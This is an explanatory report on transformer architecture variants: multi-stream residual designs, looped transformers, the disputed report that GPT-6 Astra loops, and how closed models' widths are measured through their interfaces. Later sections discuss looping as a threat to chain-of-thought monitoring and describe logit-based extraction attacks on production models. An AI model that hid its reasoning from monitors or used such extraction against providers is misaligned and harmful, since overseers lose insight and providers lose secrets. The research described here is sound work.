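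Stacking more layers doesn't undo the constraint, because the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. *mHC-lite* (2026) describes this as stability like that of a plain copy. But repeated strong mixing makes the streams nearly identical, which defeats the purpose of having several. In the example, one round of mixing shrinks the gap between the two streams from 8 to 3.2, and ten rounds with nothing but mixing would shrink it to below 0.001.

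To get a doubly stochastic matrix, mHC takes the exponentials of unconstrained numbers, which makes them positive. It then rescales the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, so some amplification remains, but in the 27-billion-parameter model it peaked at about 1.6.

### What mHC gained and cost

Xie and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using four streams. The advantage over ordinary residual connections shrank only slightly as the models grew. At the largest size, the average over eight benchmarks was 53.1% for the ordinary design, 56.7% for unconstrained hyper-connections and 57.6% for mHC, the constrained version. mHC beat unconstrained hyper-connections on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems.

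The extra arithmetic is negligible, but moving the data slows training. A straightforward implementation with four streams moves about eleven times as much data to and from memory around each layer as an ordinary residual connection does. The DeepSeek engineers cut the extra training time to 6.7% by combining operations and recomputing some values instead of storing them.

DeepSeek then used mHC in its flagship model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, both versions have four streams and use 20 rounds of rescaling. V4-Pro therefore carries 28,672 numbers per token between layers, although each layer still reads and writes vectors of 7,168 numbers. So mHC works at a scale of more than a trillion parameters. V4's benchmark scores don't show how much mHC contributed, since DeepSeek changed the attention layers and the optimiser at the same time.

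### Removing the mixing

Xie and colleagues had credited most of the improvement to mixing. In their test of unconstrained hyper-connections, learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights brought the total reduction to only 0.027. But they added mixing first, so any benefit that either part could have provided was credited to mixing.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested more combinations of the parts on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. "None" in the table means H_res is the identity matrix, so each stream bypasses the layer unchanged.

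| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | Single stream | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |

Unconstrained mixing and learned read and write weights each work without the other, but doubly stochastic mixing on its own has no measurable effect. The constraint that makes mixing safe therefore seems to remove most of its value, and mHC's gains come mainly from the learned weights.

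The version with learned weights and no mixing is called identity hyper-connections. It can't amplify a signal through repeated mixing, so it doesn't need the rescaling procedure. *GHC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Tencent adopted it for Hy4 preview. The paper also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Next, which leaves the streams unmixed but learns a separate read weight for each number in a stream. The single-stream Qwen3.8-Max does not use this design.

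Removing the mixing doesn't save much time in a wide model, because each layer still has to read and write all the streams. SimpleHC, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, handles four layers as a group:

1. At the start of the group, it reads the streams once and computes the read and write weights for all four layers.
2. It also prepares each layer's input from the streams as they stand at that point.
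3. As the layers run, it adds the outputs of earlier layers in the group to the inputs of later ones, scaled by the appropriate weights.
4. At the end, it writes all four outputs to the streams together.

In the widest model timed, SimpleHC added 2.4% to training time, compared with about 7% for both mHC and identity hyper-connections. Without the third step, the 15-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 1.660 to 1.705, which is worse than with an ordinary residual stream. In a model with 30 billion parameters, SimpleHC averaged 63.1 on 14 benchmarks, mHC 62.9 and the ordinary design 59.3. The 0.2 difference between SimpleHC and mHC is too small to show that SimpleHC is better, but SimpleHC matches mHC while adding less training time.

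The team also trained a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the normal learning rate to provoke instability. The gradients of mHC spiked to nearly 2 million, while those of SimpleHC and identity hyper-connections stayed bounded. DeepSeek's success with V4 suggests that mHC is stable enough under normal settings, but this test gives another reason to prefer the simpler design.

### More than four streams

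Most of these designs use four streams because adding more has brought little benefit. *xHC* (2026) found that going from 4 to 16 streams with mHC lowered the loss of a 2.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.006 and increased training computation by 32%.

The paper gives two reasons. Each layer produces one output vector, and every stream receives a scaled copy of it, so extra streams soon become redundant. The compute needed to produce the mixing matrix also grows with the cube of the number of streams, so 16 streams need 64 times as much as 4.

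The proposed design, xHC, keeps 16 streams but updates only 4 of them at each layer. Some streams are always updated, and a router chooses the rest of the 4, much as in a mixture of experts. Every layer can still read all 16. To give the streams more varied information, xHC also combines each feed-forward layer's output with its outputs at nearby earlier tokens.

In a model with 18 billion parameters, xHC raised the average benchmark score from 44.8 with mHC to 48.8. Some of that gain could come from the information about nearby tokens rather than the larger number of streams. xHC needs only 4.1% more computation than an ordinary residual model, but the increase in training time is again larger. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 27.7% in a wide model. A lighter version, xHC-Flash, cuts memory traffic by nearly half.

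Li and colleagues removed the same bottleneck differently, by splitting each layer into parts, such as sets of attention heads. In their grouped hyper-connections, each part reads its own combination of the streams and writes its own output. In a model with 430 million parameters, going from four streams to eight lowered the loss by 0.0195 with grouped hyper-connections and by 0.0028 with identity hyper-connections. This supports the explanation that the main limit was the narrow connection between layers and streams rather than the number of streams.

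*Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the existing residual stream instead of widening it. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this kept part of the benefit of widening while using less memory.

### Attention across layers

Moonshot's Attention Residuals, the design in Kimi K3, let a layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers. Li and colleagues show that this method and hyper-connections are both variations on one formula. If o(0) is the token's embedding and o(i) is the output of layer i, then the input to layer l is

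u(l) = a(l,0) o(0) + a(l,1) o(1) + … + a(l,l−1) o(l−1)

In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, every weight a is 1. In hyper-connections, a depends on how the earlier layer writes to the streams, how the layers in between mix them, and how the current layer reads them. With identity hyper-connections, a is the sum over streams of the earlier layer's write weight times the current layer's read weight.

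Attention Residuals compute the weights directly. Each layer compares its learned query with a normalised copy of every earlier output to get a score for each, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If the embedding and the outputs of the first two layers score 0, 0 and 2, the third layer's input is 11% embedding, 11% first output and 79% second output, after rounding. This is the operation attention performs across tokens, applied across the layers at one token.

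The full version has to keep every earlier output available, which causes a lot of memory traffic in a deep network. A block version groups neighbouring layers, adds up their outputs and attends to the sums. In the 430-million-parameter model, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 2.0713 with ordinary residual connections, 2.0363 with the block version and 2.0322 with the full version. Identity hyper-connections with four streams reached 2.0351, so the two approaches gained about the same amount at this size.

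### Do models use the extra streams?

Lower loss shows that the additional streams help, but it doesn't show what they hold. To investigate this in *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. They set two of the streams to zero at one layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two and measured how much of that change this reversed.

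Restoring a single stream repaired between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. The team found no case in which the model needed both streams in a pair, so the two streams share much of their content. But some streams were more useful than others. When streams 1 and 3 were both missing, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%.

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports a more extreme imbalance, called stream collapse, in small language models with four streams. One stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. It also grew much larger than the others in the deeper layers and held most of the interpretable features the researchers could identify.

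They suggest the imbalance arises because all the streams start as identical copies. If one gains a slight advantage early in training, layers read from it more and write to it more, which increases the advantage. To test this, they multiplied each copy of the embedding by its own learned scale, so the streams differed slightly from the start. This reduced the imbalance and lowered the medium-sized model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65.

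The mixing matrices in these models were also close to the identity after the first few layers. When the researchers fixed five of every six matrices to the identity, perplexity improved slightly in the medium model and barely changed in the large one. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for models with 15 and 30 billion parameters. The evidence for a dominant stream comes only from models much smaller than DeepSeek V4, and nobody has shown whether V4 has one.

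Other experiments suggest that streams take on different roles when they are trained for different objectives. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained search models to match documents both by keywords and by meaning. When both objectives used all the streams, the streams stayed very similar throughout the network. When each objective had its own streams, they diverged in the last layers, and the smaller two-stream model's average score on 13 search benchmarks rose from 0.431 to 0.449. An ordinary language model is trained only to predict the next token, which may be why its streams overlap so much.

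Work in a diffusion language model divides naturally, because some positions hold known text and others hold tokens the model has to fill in. Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that a second stream helped a model with 337 million parameters. One stream preserved what the early layers had computed about each token, while the other gathered evidence for the missing tokens. Late layers then reused the preserved information. An ordinary residual stream would have mixed it with everything the middle layers added.

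### Extending the residual connection

These designs mostly extend the residual principle. In identity hyper-connections, each stream is still a running total that every layer adds to. Learned weights control how layers read from and write to the streams, but the shortcut remains a plain copy. This is consistent with 2016 results from image networks, where putting learned gates on the shortcut made training worse. In mHC, mixing changes the individual streams but preserves their sum.

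Attention Residuals go further by replacing the running total with a new weighted sum of earlier outputs for each layer. A layer can give an earlier output almost no weight, so an output isn't guaranteed to reach every later layer at full strength. But each layer's input is still a sum, and information can still skip any number of layers.

The changes matter more for anyone who wants to read the residual stream. In an mHC model, each token position has four vectors at every depth, and each layer may read a different combination of them. Their average is easier to work with because, as Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues point out, doubly stochastic mixing leaves it unchanged. The average therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream with an adjustable strength for each addition. But a researcher who looked only at the average could miss information that differs between the streams, and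 might not notice that the model had several.

It isn't publicly known whether any of the leading closed models use these designs, and a model using any of them could still be called "transformer-based." Because the reported gains require only a few percent more training time, it is plausible that at least one closed developer has moved beyond a single residual stream, but this is not evidence that any has.

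## What is a looped transformer, and does GPT-6 Astra use one?

A looped transformer sends each token through some or all of its blocks several times before producing an output, using the same weights each time. Hyper-connections change what passes between blocks, but each token still goes through every block once. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a news report said that Astra uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist replied without confirming or denying it.

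### The same blocks again

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, is the simplest example Raschka gives. It has 22 blocks. After the last one, the vector at each token position goes back to the first block, and all 22 run again. The model therefore applies a block 44 times before it outputs a token.

At every step the residual stream changes as usual, from x to x + F(x), where F is everything the block computes. A looped model differs from an ordinary 44-block model only in the order of the Fs:

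Ordinary: F₁, F₂, … F₂₂, F₂₃, F₂₄, … F₄₄

Looped: F₁, F₂, … F₂₂, F₁, F₂, … F₂₂

On the second pass, a block reads a stream that contains its output from the first pass and whatever the later blocks computed from it. This helps when a problem needs the same operation twice. Suppose a model has to name the mother of Ada's mother, and it stores facts about mothers in block 10. On the first pass, block 10 adds Ada's mother to the stream. An ordinary network would need a second copy of such facts in a later block. A looped network runs block 10 again with Ada's mother in the stream and can look up that woman's mother.

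The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single block repeatedly. *What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?* (Wang, 2026) describes an extreme recent case, a network with only 7 million parameters that loops over its hidden state and writes no intermediate text. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

### What looping saves

Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs but saves almost nothing else. In Nanbeige, the embedding and output layers hold about a quarter of the 3 billion parameters, which leaves about 2.25 billion for the 22 blocks. Another 22 blocks with their own weights would add about 2.25 billion more.

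| | 22 blocks, one pass | 22 blocks, two passes | 44 blocks, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 3 billion | About 5.25 billion |
| Block applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Sets of keys and values cached per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

The cache doubles because the residual stream has changed by the second pass, so each block computes new keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried using one cache for both passes. This halved the cache's memory use, but the model did worse, and they released the version with separate caches. Training also takes about as much compute as it would for 44 different blocks, because the gradient has to pass back through both passes.

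News coverage of Astra has sometimes confused these requirements. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) wrote for Fortune that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. That can be true compared with a larger model of the same quality, but looping a given set of blocks increases the computation needed for each token.

Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs its 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block applications. That is twice the depth of Kimi K3, though Ouro-Thinking has about a thousandth as many parameters.

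### Where to loop and when to stop

A model can loop only some of its blocks. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, runs its first two blocks once, loops the next four, and then runs the last two once. At the start of each loop, it joins the output of the first two blocks to the state left by the previous loop, and a learned projection turns the pair into the input for the middle blocks. The middle blocks therefore receive information from the original text on every pass. With 32 loops, Huginn makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 block applications from eight stored blocks.

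Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, levelled off after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming problems benefited from more.

Experiments from June 2025, which Raschka also describes, support this. Looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved the model's performance on multi-step mathematics problems. In the example of Ada's grandmother, a second pass lets the model use a stored fact again, but it can't supply one the model never stored.

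Easy tokens may not need every pass, and designers have tried several ways to let the model decide:

- In the Universal Transformer, a small learned function gives each position a probability of stopping after each step. The model adds these up and stops when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a token would stop after the third step.
- Ouro has a similar learned gate. However, its published code runs all four passes before choosing which one supplies the output, so stopping early saves no computation.
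- Huginn can compare its predictions for the next token after two successive loops, and stop once they barely differ.
- Mixture-of-Recursions, another design from 2025, uses a router like the one in a mixture of experts. In one version the router picks the tokens that continue at each pass, and in the other it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the outset.

The Mixture-of-Recursions router uses the token's vector, which includes information about the context, so the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another.

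A model seems to need training with loops before it can benefit from them. In *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, the small Lithuanian firm Digisensus ran some middle layers of two finished Qwen3.8 models two or three times without retraining. None of the dozens of settings it tried improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by more than chance could explain. An earlier paper reported that the same method gained 2.6 percentage points on a 4-billion-parameter model, but at most 1.1 points on a 30-billion-parameter one.

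### Whether the extra passes pay

A second pass takes as much computation as new blocks would, so a developer has to ask whether that computation would be more useful elsewhere. Mixture-of-Recursions found that an ordinary transformer did best at 135 million parameters for the same training compute. In larger models, the looped design caught up and often did better, especially when training compute was small. With the most training compute, several of the designs performed almost equally well.

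SMELT, a study from September 2026, made a stricter comparison. It used mixture-of-experts models and ran the middle half of the blocks twice. In a network of 80 blocks, that would mean 20 + 40 × 2 + 20 = 120 applications, or half as many again. The researchers compensated in three steps:

1. They narrowed the residual stream until each token needed about as much computation as before. If a block's work grows with the square of the width, as it roughly does in short texts, the stream has to be about 18% narrower.
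2. Narrower blocks have fewer parameters, so they added experts until the total matched again.
3. They adjusted the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size.

The researchers tested models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and estimated that the looped design needs 6.8 to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. The estimate comes from curves fitted to the results and applies only to the range of compute they studied. A saving of this size would interest any developer of large models, but it is too small to explain a big jump in ability between two generations.

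More loops don't seem to be better at larger scale. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on LessWrong, includes a research survey that Claude Fable wrote, mostly of papers the post's author had not read. According to the survey, Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. In one set of small experiments, a plain looped transformer got worse somewhere between three and six loops and broke down at nine. The survey might contain mistakes, but Nanbeige and SMELT also settled on two passes.

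The blog Astral Codex Ten gives another reason a company wouldn't loop a model a thousand times. For a fixed amount of computation, more loops per token leave fewer tokens for the chain of thought. A model like Nanbeige could write 1,000 tokens with two passes each or 2,000 tokens with one pass each. The written tokens also serve as notes the model can refer back to later.

### Depth and time

A looped transformer sends the state at a position back through the blocks at that same position, whereas the translation networks of 2014 carried a hidden state from one word to the next.

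This limits how long the model can compute without writing anything. In Nanbeige, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token is 44 blocks, however long the text becomes. If the model also passed its final state to the next token, the chain would grow with every token and reach 44,000 blocks after 1,000 tokens. Such a design gives up parallel training, which looping keeps.

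The Full-bandwidth Transformer, from August 2026, does carry a state between tokens. It uses a learned gate to combine the final vector at one token with the embedding of the next. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written working on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the reduction disappeared once researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

People use "neuralese", meaning reasoning in vectors instead of words, for both designs, but the report about Astra concerns only looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* compares the reported design to Huginn, which passes nothing between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer does.

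### The report about Astra

The claim that Astra uses looping first appeared on 1 September 2026 in the technology publication The Information. Its programme notes from the next day, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, refer to Astra's "new looping reasoning architecture". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the claim came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who called the technique recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn says only part of the network loops.

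The report alarmed safety researchers because a model that computes more before each token may write less of its reasoning in readable text. Its main weakness as evidence about the architecture is that it relies on one source, who could be an engineer who worked on the network or someone who heard about it and misunderstood a detail. In his first comments, Raschka acknowledged that the journalist might have meant a different technique or misunderstood looping.

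Three later pieces present OpenAI's use of recurrent depth as fact, but they add little evidence for it. Kahn's article cites The Information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, from October, and the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* offer no second source for the architecture.

### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

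A computation graph is a diagram of every operation in a network, with arrows showing which results each operation uses. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each application of a block appears separately in the graph, even if it shares weights with another, so 22 blocks applied twice are as deep as 44 blocks applied once.

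Astral Codex Ten illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4 had 120 layers, though OpenAI has never published the real number. If each layer is one block, "within a factor of two" would mean anywhere from 60 to 240 blocks. The designs in this table are invented.

| Design | Blocks stored | Depth | Fits the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 180 | 180 | Yes |
| All blocks run twice | 90 | 180 | Yes |
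| 20 first, 40 looped four times, 20 last | 80 | 200 | Yes |
| All blocks run ten times | 100 | 1,000 | No |

The statement therefore rules out only heavy looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, but the statement is equally consistent with two loops or no looping.

It also describes Astra only as OpenAI runs it now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the model might have a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. Huginn has such a dial because its developers trained it with varying numbers of loops. The failed experiments on finished Qwen models suggest that a network without such training wouldn't benefit from more loops, so whether Astra would benefit depends on how OpenAI trained it.

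Pachocki's choice of words is some evidence for looping. If Astra didn't loop, he could have said so, and that would have calmed people faster than a comparison with a model whose depth is secret. Hashim noted that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and OpenAI referred Hashim back to the same post when he asked for more detail. On the other hand, depth is what matters for safety whether or not a model loops, and OpenAI has avoided describing its architectures since 2023. Pachocki might therefore have written the same post about an ordinary transformer if he wanted to reassure people without discussing its design.

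The phrase "confused reporting" doesn't establish whether GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer either. Raschka takes it to refer to the claim that looping hides the chain of thought. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that OpenAI "disputes that reporting", but doesn't specify which part.

Kahn's article says that OpenAI researchers had described limiting how much they used looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. If accurate, this would amount to confirmation that Astra uses looping. But nothing Kahn quotes from Pachocki contains this, and the LessWrong post attributes the same point to The Information's article. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, but in the post as Raschka reproduces it, Pachocki promises only to write about why monitoring a chain of thought is becoming less reliable, "for reasons not contingent on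 architecture changes".

### What has come out since

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, covers alignment, monitoring and the pace of AI research, and none of its headings concerns the design of the network. OpenAI names no architecture in the training section of Astra's system card, but it does report in the card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This difference and Astra's shorter reasoning could come from looping, but they could also come from better training.

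Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, blaming the decline on more intelligent models and not on "architecture changes". Gizmodo calls the phrase "almost certainly a reference to recurrent depth". Korbak and Pachocki both used it, which suggests that Astra's architecture did change in some way, though they were responding to a story about an architecture change and may only have been repeating its terms.

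In November, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). In the summary, they write that "some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning", meaning reasoning without a written chain of thought, but they don't identify the changes there or say that Astra has them. They also list lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text, as a cause of the same improvement. This fits Pachocki's September remark, since better prediction would make models less dependent on written reasoning even without a change in architecture.

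OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October is a weaker clue. Understanding AI reports that the three mentioned rumours inside the company that they had tipped off The Information, and denied having done so. Such rumours make more sense if colleagues believed the story came from inside OpenAI, though a real leak can get technical details wrong.

On 5 December, three months after the report, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. Pachocki's figure covers the models OpenAI had in early September, so we can't use it to determine how deep GPT-6.2 is.

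Raschka considers it "highly likely" that Astra uses some form of looping, citing the report, the good results of looping in research, and Pachocki's statement. The research makes the claim plausible, since SMELT's saving would appeal to a company that trains models as large as OpenAI's, but it can't show that OpenAI chose looping. Raschka himself points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. The report is therefore the main evidence. Raschka also thinks that Astra owes its abilities mainly to better training data and methods, which is consistent with the modest gains from looping in published experiments.

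Astra probably loops some of its blocks a few times. The evidence is a specific report from someone said to know the project, followed by a careful reply that avoided the obvious denial. This is better evidence than outsiders usually get about a closed model, but the report still comes from one anonymous source.

### The theory about Claude Mythos

People on X had made the same claim about Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, on much less evidence. They proposed that looping explained why the model was so capable, and one of them, Sigrid Jin, called this a "looped transformer theory". Supporters of the theory infer this from how the model behaves and cite no one who has seen the network.

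The programmer Kye Gomez turned it into software. OpenMythos is a public code repository that implements a looped transformer with first, looped and last blocks, much like Huginn, and adds a mixture of experts. Its settings range from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters and up to 64 loops. Each loop updates the hidden state h as follows:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + T(h(t), e)

Here e is the output of the first blocks, T is the transformer computation, and A and B are learned. The loop applies A repeatedly, so a value above 1 could make the state explode, as unconstrained mixing can in hyper-connections. The code keeps A below 1, a method Gomez took from Parcae, a looped design published in 2026.

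None of this is information about Claude. In a disclaimer, Gomez describes the project as a theoretical reconstruction based on public research and speculation, with no connection to Anthropic. He chose the number of loops, the width and the number of experts himself. OpenMythos would run the same way if Mythos were an ordinary transformer, so the fact that it runs isn't evidence either way. Training it to match Mythos on every benchmark would show only that a looped model can reach those scores.

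The rest of the documentation makes stronger claims than the disclaimer. It describes Parcae's method as "the most likely class of solution Anthropic used" to make Mythos trainable, and says that Mythos "almost certainly" has a learned stopping rule. Both statements assume that Mythos loops. The documentation also treats strong reasoning and uneven recall of facts as signs of looping, but gives no measurements of either.

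The argument from GraphWalks rests on benchmark scores. GraphWalks fills a long prompt with the connections of a network and asks the model to find the points a given number of steps from a starting point. Wang reports that Mythos scored 80% on the version with the longest prompts, up to a million tokens, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. This kind of search repeatedly looks up the neighbours of the points found so far. Looping suits such tasks, so Wang calls the jump consistent with a looped design, but adds that this is "still speculation".

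The same jump could have other causes. With prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a model can fail because it can't find the right connection, and better attention or more training on long texts would help. A model can also write out the search one step at a time in its chain of thought, which doesn't require looping. Mythos was also newer and generally more capable than Opus 4.6, so we would expect it to score higher whatever its architecture.

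A more informative test would increase the number of steps in the search while keeping the prompt the same length and preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. If Mythos could manage many more steps than other models with similar scores on other tests, that would suggest greater depth. But as Pachocki's statement shows, greater depth could come from more blocks as easily as from loops.

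Anthropic's account of a single feedforward pass covers only Opus 4.6 and earlier models, so it doesn't refute the theory that Mythos uses looping. But no inside source supports the theory, Anthropic hasn't responded to it, and the only evidence is one benchmark result that several other changes could explain. The theory remains possible, mainly because any developer might reasonably try looping.

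### Looped models under the three definitions

If Astra or Mythos loops, it fails the strictest definition of a transformer, as GPT-3 did. It would still belong to the wider family of attention-based models, because every pass uses attention, and to the even looser category of deep residual networks.

The effect on the residual stream depends on the kind of loop. In the simplest design, the stream is one running total across all the passes, as if the network had more layers. In Huginn, the learned projection at the start of each loop transforms the stream, so the running total does not carry over unchanged. The report about Astra names the technique but does not specify the kind of loop, so even if it is correct, we don't know which kind of residual stream Astra has.

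## What can be measured through a closed model's programming interface?

Outsiders have measured the exact width of the vector that goes into the final projection of some closed models. In an ordinary transformer, this is also the width of the residual stream. The measurement uses only the model's outputs, but these must include the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the text. Several companies' interfaces provided enough of this information in early 2024, but those of the leading models in late 2026 mostly don't.

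### Why the outputs reveal the width

The final projection multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix, W, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector holds d numbers, W has d columns, and every list of logits is a weighted sum of those columns. The number of independent ways the lists can vary, called their rank, is therefore at most d, however large the vocabulary is.

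Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. Its final projection gives "tea" the vector (1, 0), "milk" (0, 1), "cup" (1, 1), "salt" (1, −1) and "jam" (2, 1). Three prompts produce these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | tea | milk | cup | salt | jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

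An outsider can see that row C is twice row A minus row B, even without access to the hidden vectors. For "jam", 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. The logits for any other prompt will also be a mixture of rows A and B. Five logits could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the width is two. Similarly, a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 produces at most 4,096 independent lists of logits, and any other list is a mixture of those.

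Interfaces usually return log-probabilities rather than logits. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a number shared by every token in the list. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a matrix of these log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the shared number and the extra dimension.

Computers also round numbers, so the lists never match a mixture perfectly. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction, where only rounding errors remain.

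### The 2024 measurements

Two groups published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested it on six open-weight models. For five of them, the result differed from the true width by at most one. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768. They found that this model's final vectors effectively vary in only 757 directions, so the method can underestimate the width of a model that doesn't use all of it.

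They then measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct complete lists of token scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of measuring the width |
|---|---|---|
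| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures, and they deleted their data. The three published widths all match those of smaller models in OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, which suggests that OpenAI reused those dimensions in its products.

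Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 output lists for less than $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs would add false dimensions. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference.

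The guess is plausible, but the argument from powers of two is weak. Neither the 1,536 that Carlini and colleagues found for babbage-002 nor the 2,880 of OpenAI's later gpt-oss-120b is a power of two. The paper's evidence supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports any exact figure.

Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, since most known transformers with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

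From the same outputs, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole projection matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, but could not determine its coordinate system. They proved that nobody can determine the matrix completely from the outputs of a transformer with residual connections, because one can rotate the residual stream's coordinates and adjust every layer's weights to match without changing the outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) points out that each full list of next-token probabilities contains the final hidden vector, again in unknown coordinates. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers.

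OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Finlayson and colleagues thought such changes were unnecessary. They argued that knowing a model's width wouldn't help a competitor copy it, and that customers could use the probabilities to check whether a company had changed a model without telling them.

### Signatures in the outputs

The possible outputs of a model with a width of 4,096 fill a 4,096-dimensional part of a much larger space. Two separately trained models almost never share the same part, so that part works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues used these signatures to tell apart successive versions of one small model saved during training. If a model's answers change but its signature doesn't, the company may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only some layers. If the signature changes too, the company has altered the final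 projection.

This kind of signature is easy to fake, because anyone who has collected enough outputs can combine them into a new list that fits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is much harder to fake, which comes from the normalisation step just before the final projection. Normalisation gives every hidden vector the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. The projection stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid (the paper calls it a high-dimensional ellipse), and every genuine list of logits lies on its surface.

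The toy model's hidden vectors have two numbers each, so the sphere is a circle. If the model normalised these vectors to a length of √2, the squares of the logits for "tea" and "milk" would always add up to 2. The list (1, 1, 2, 0, 3) passes this test, since 1² + 1² = 2. The list (2, 1, 3, 1, 5) is also a mixture of rows A and B, but 2² + 1² = 5, so the normalised model can't have produced it.

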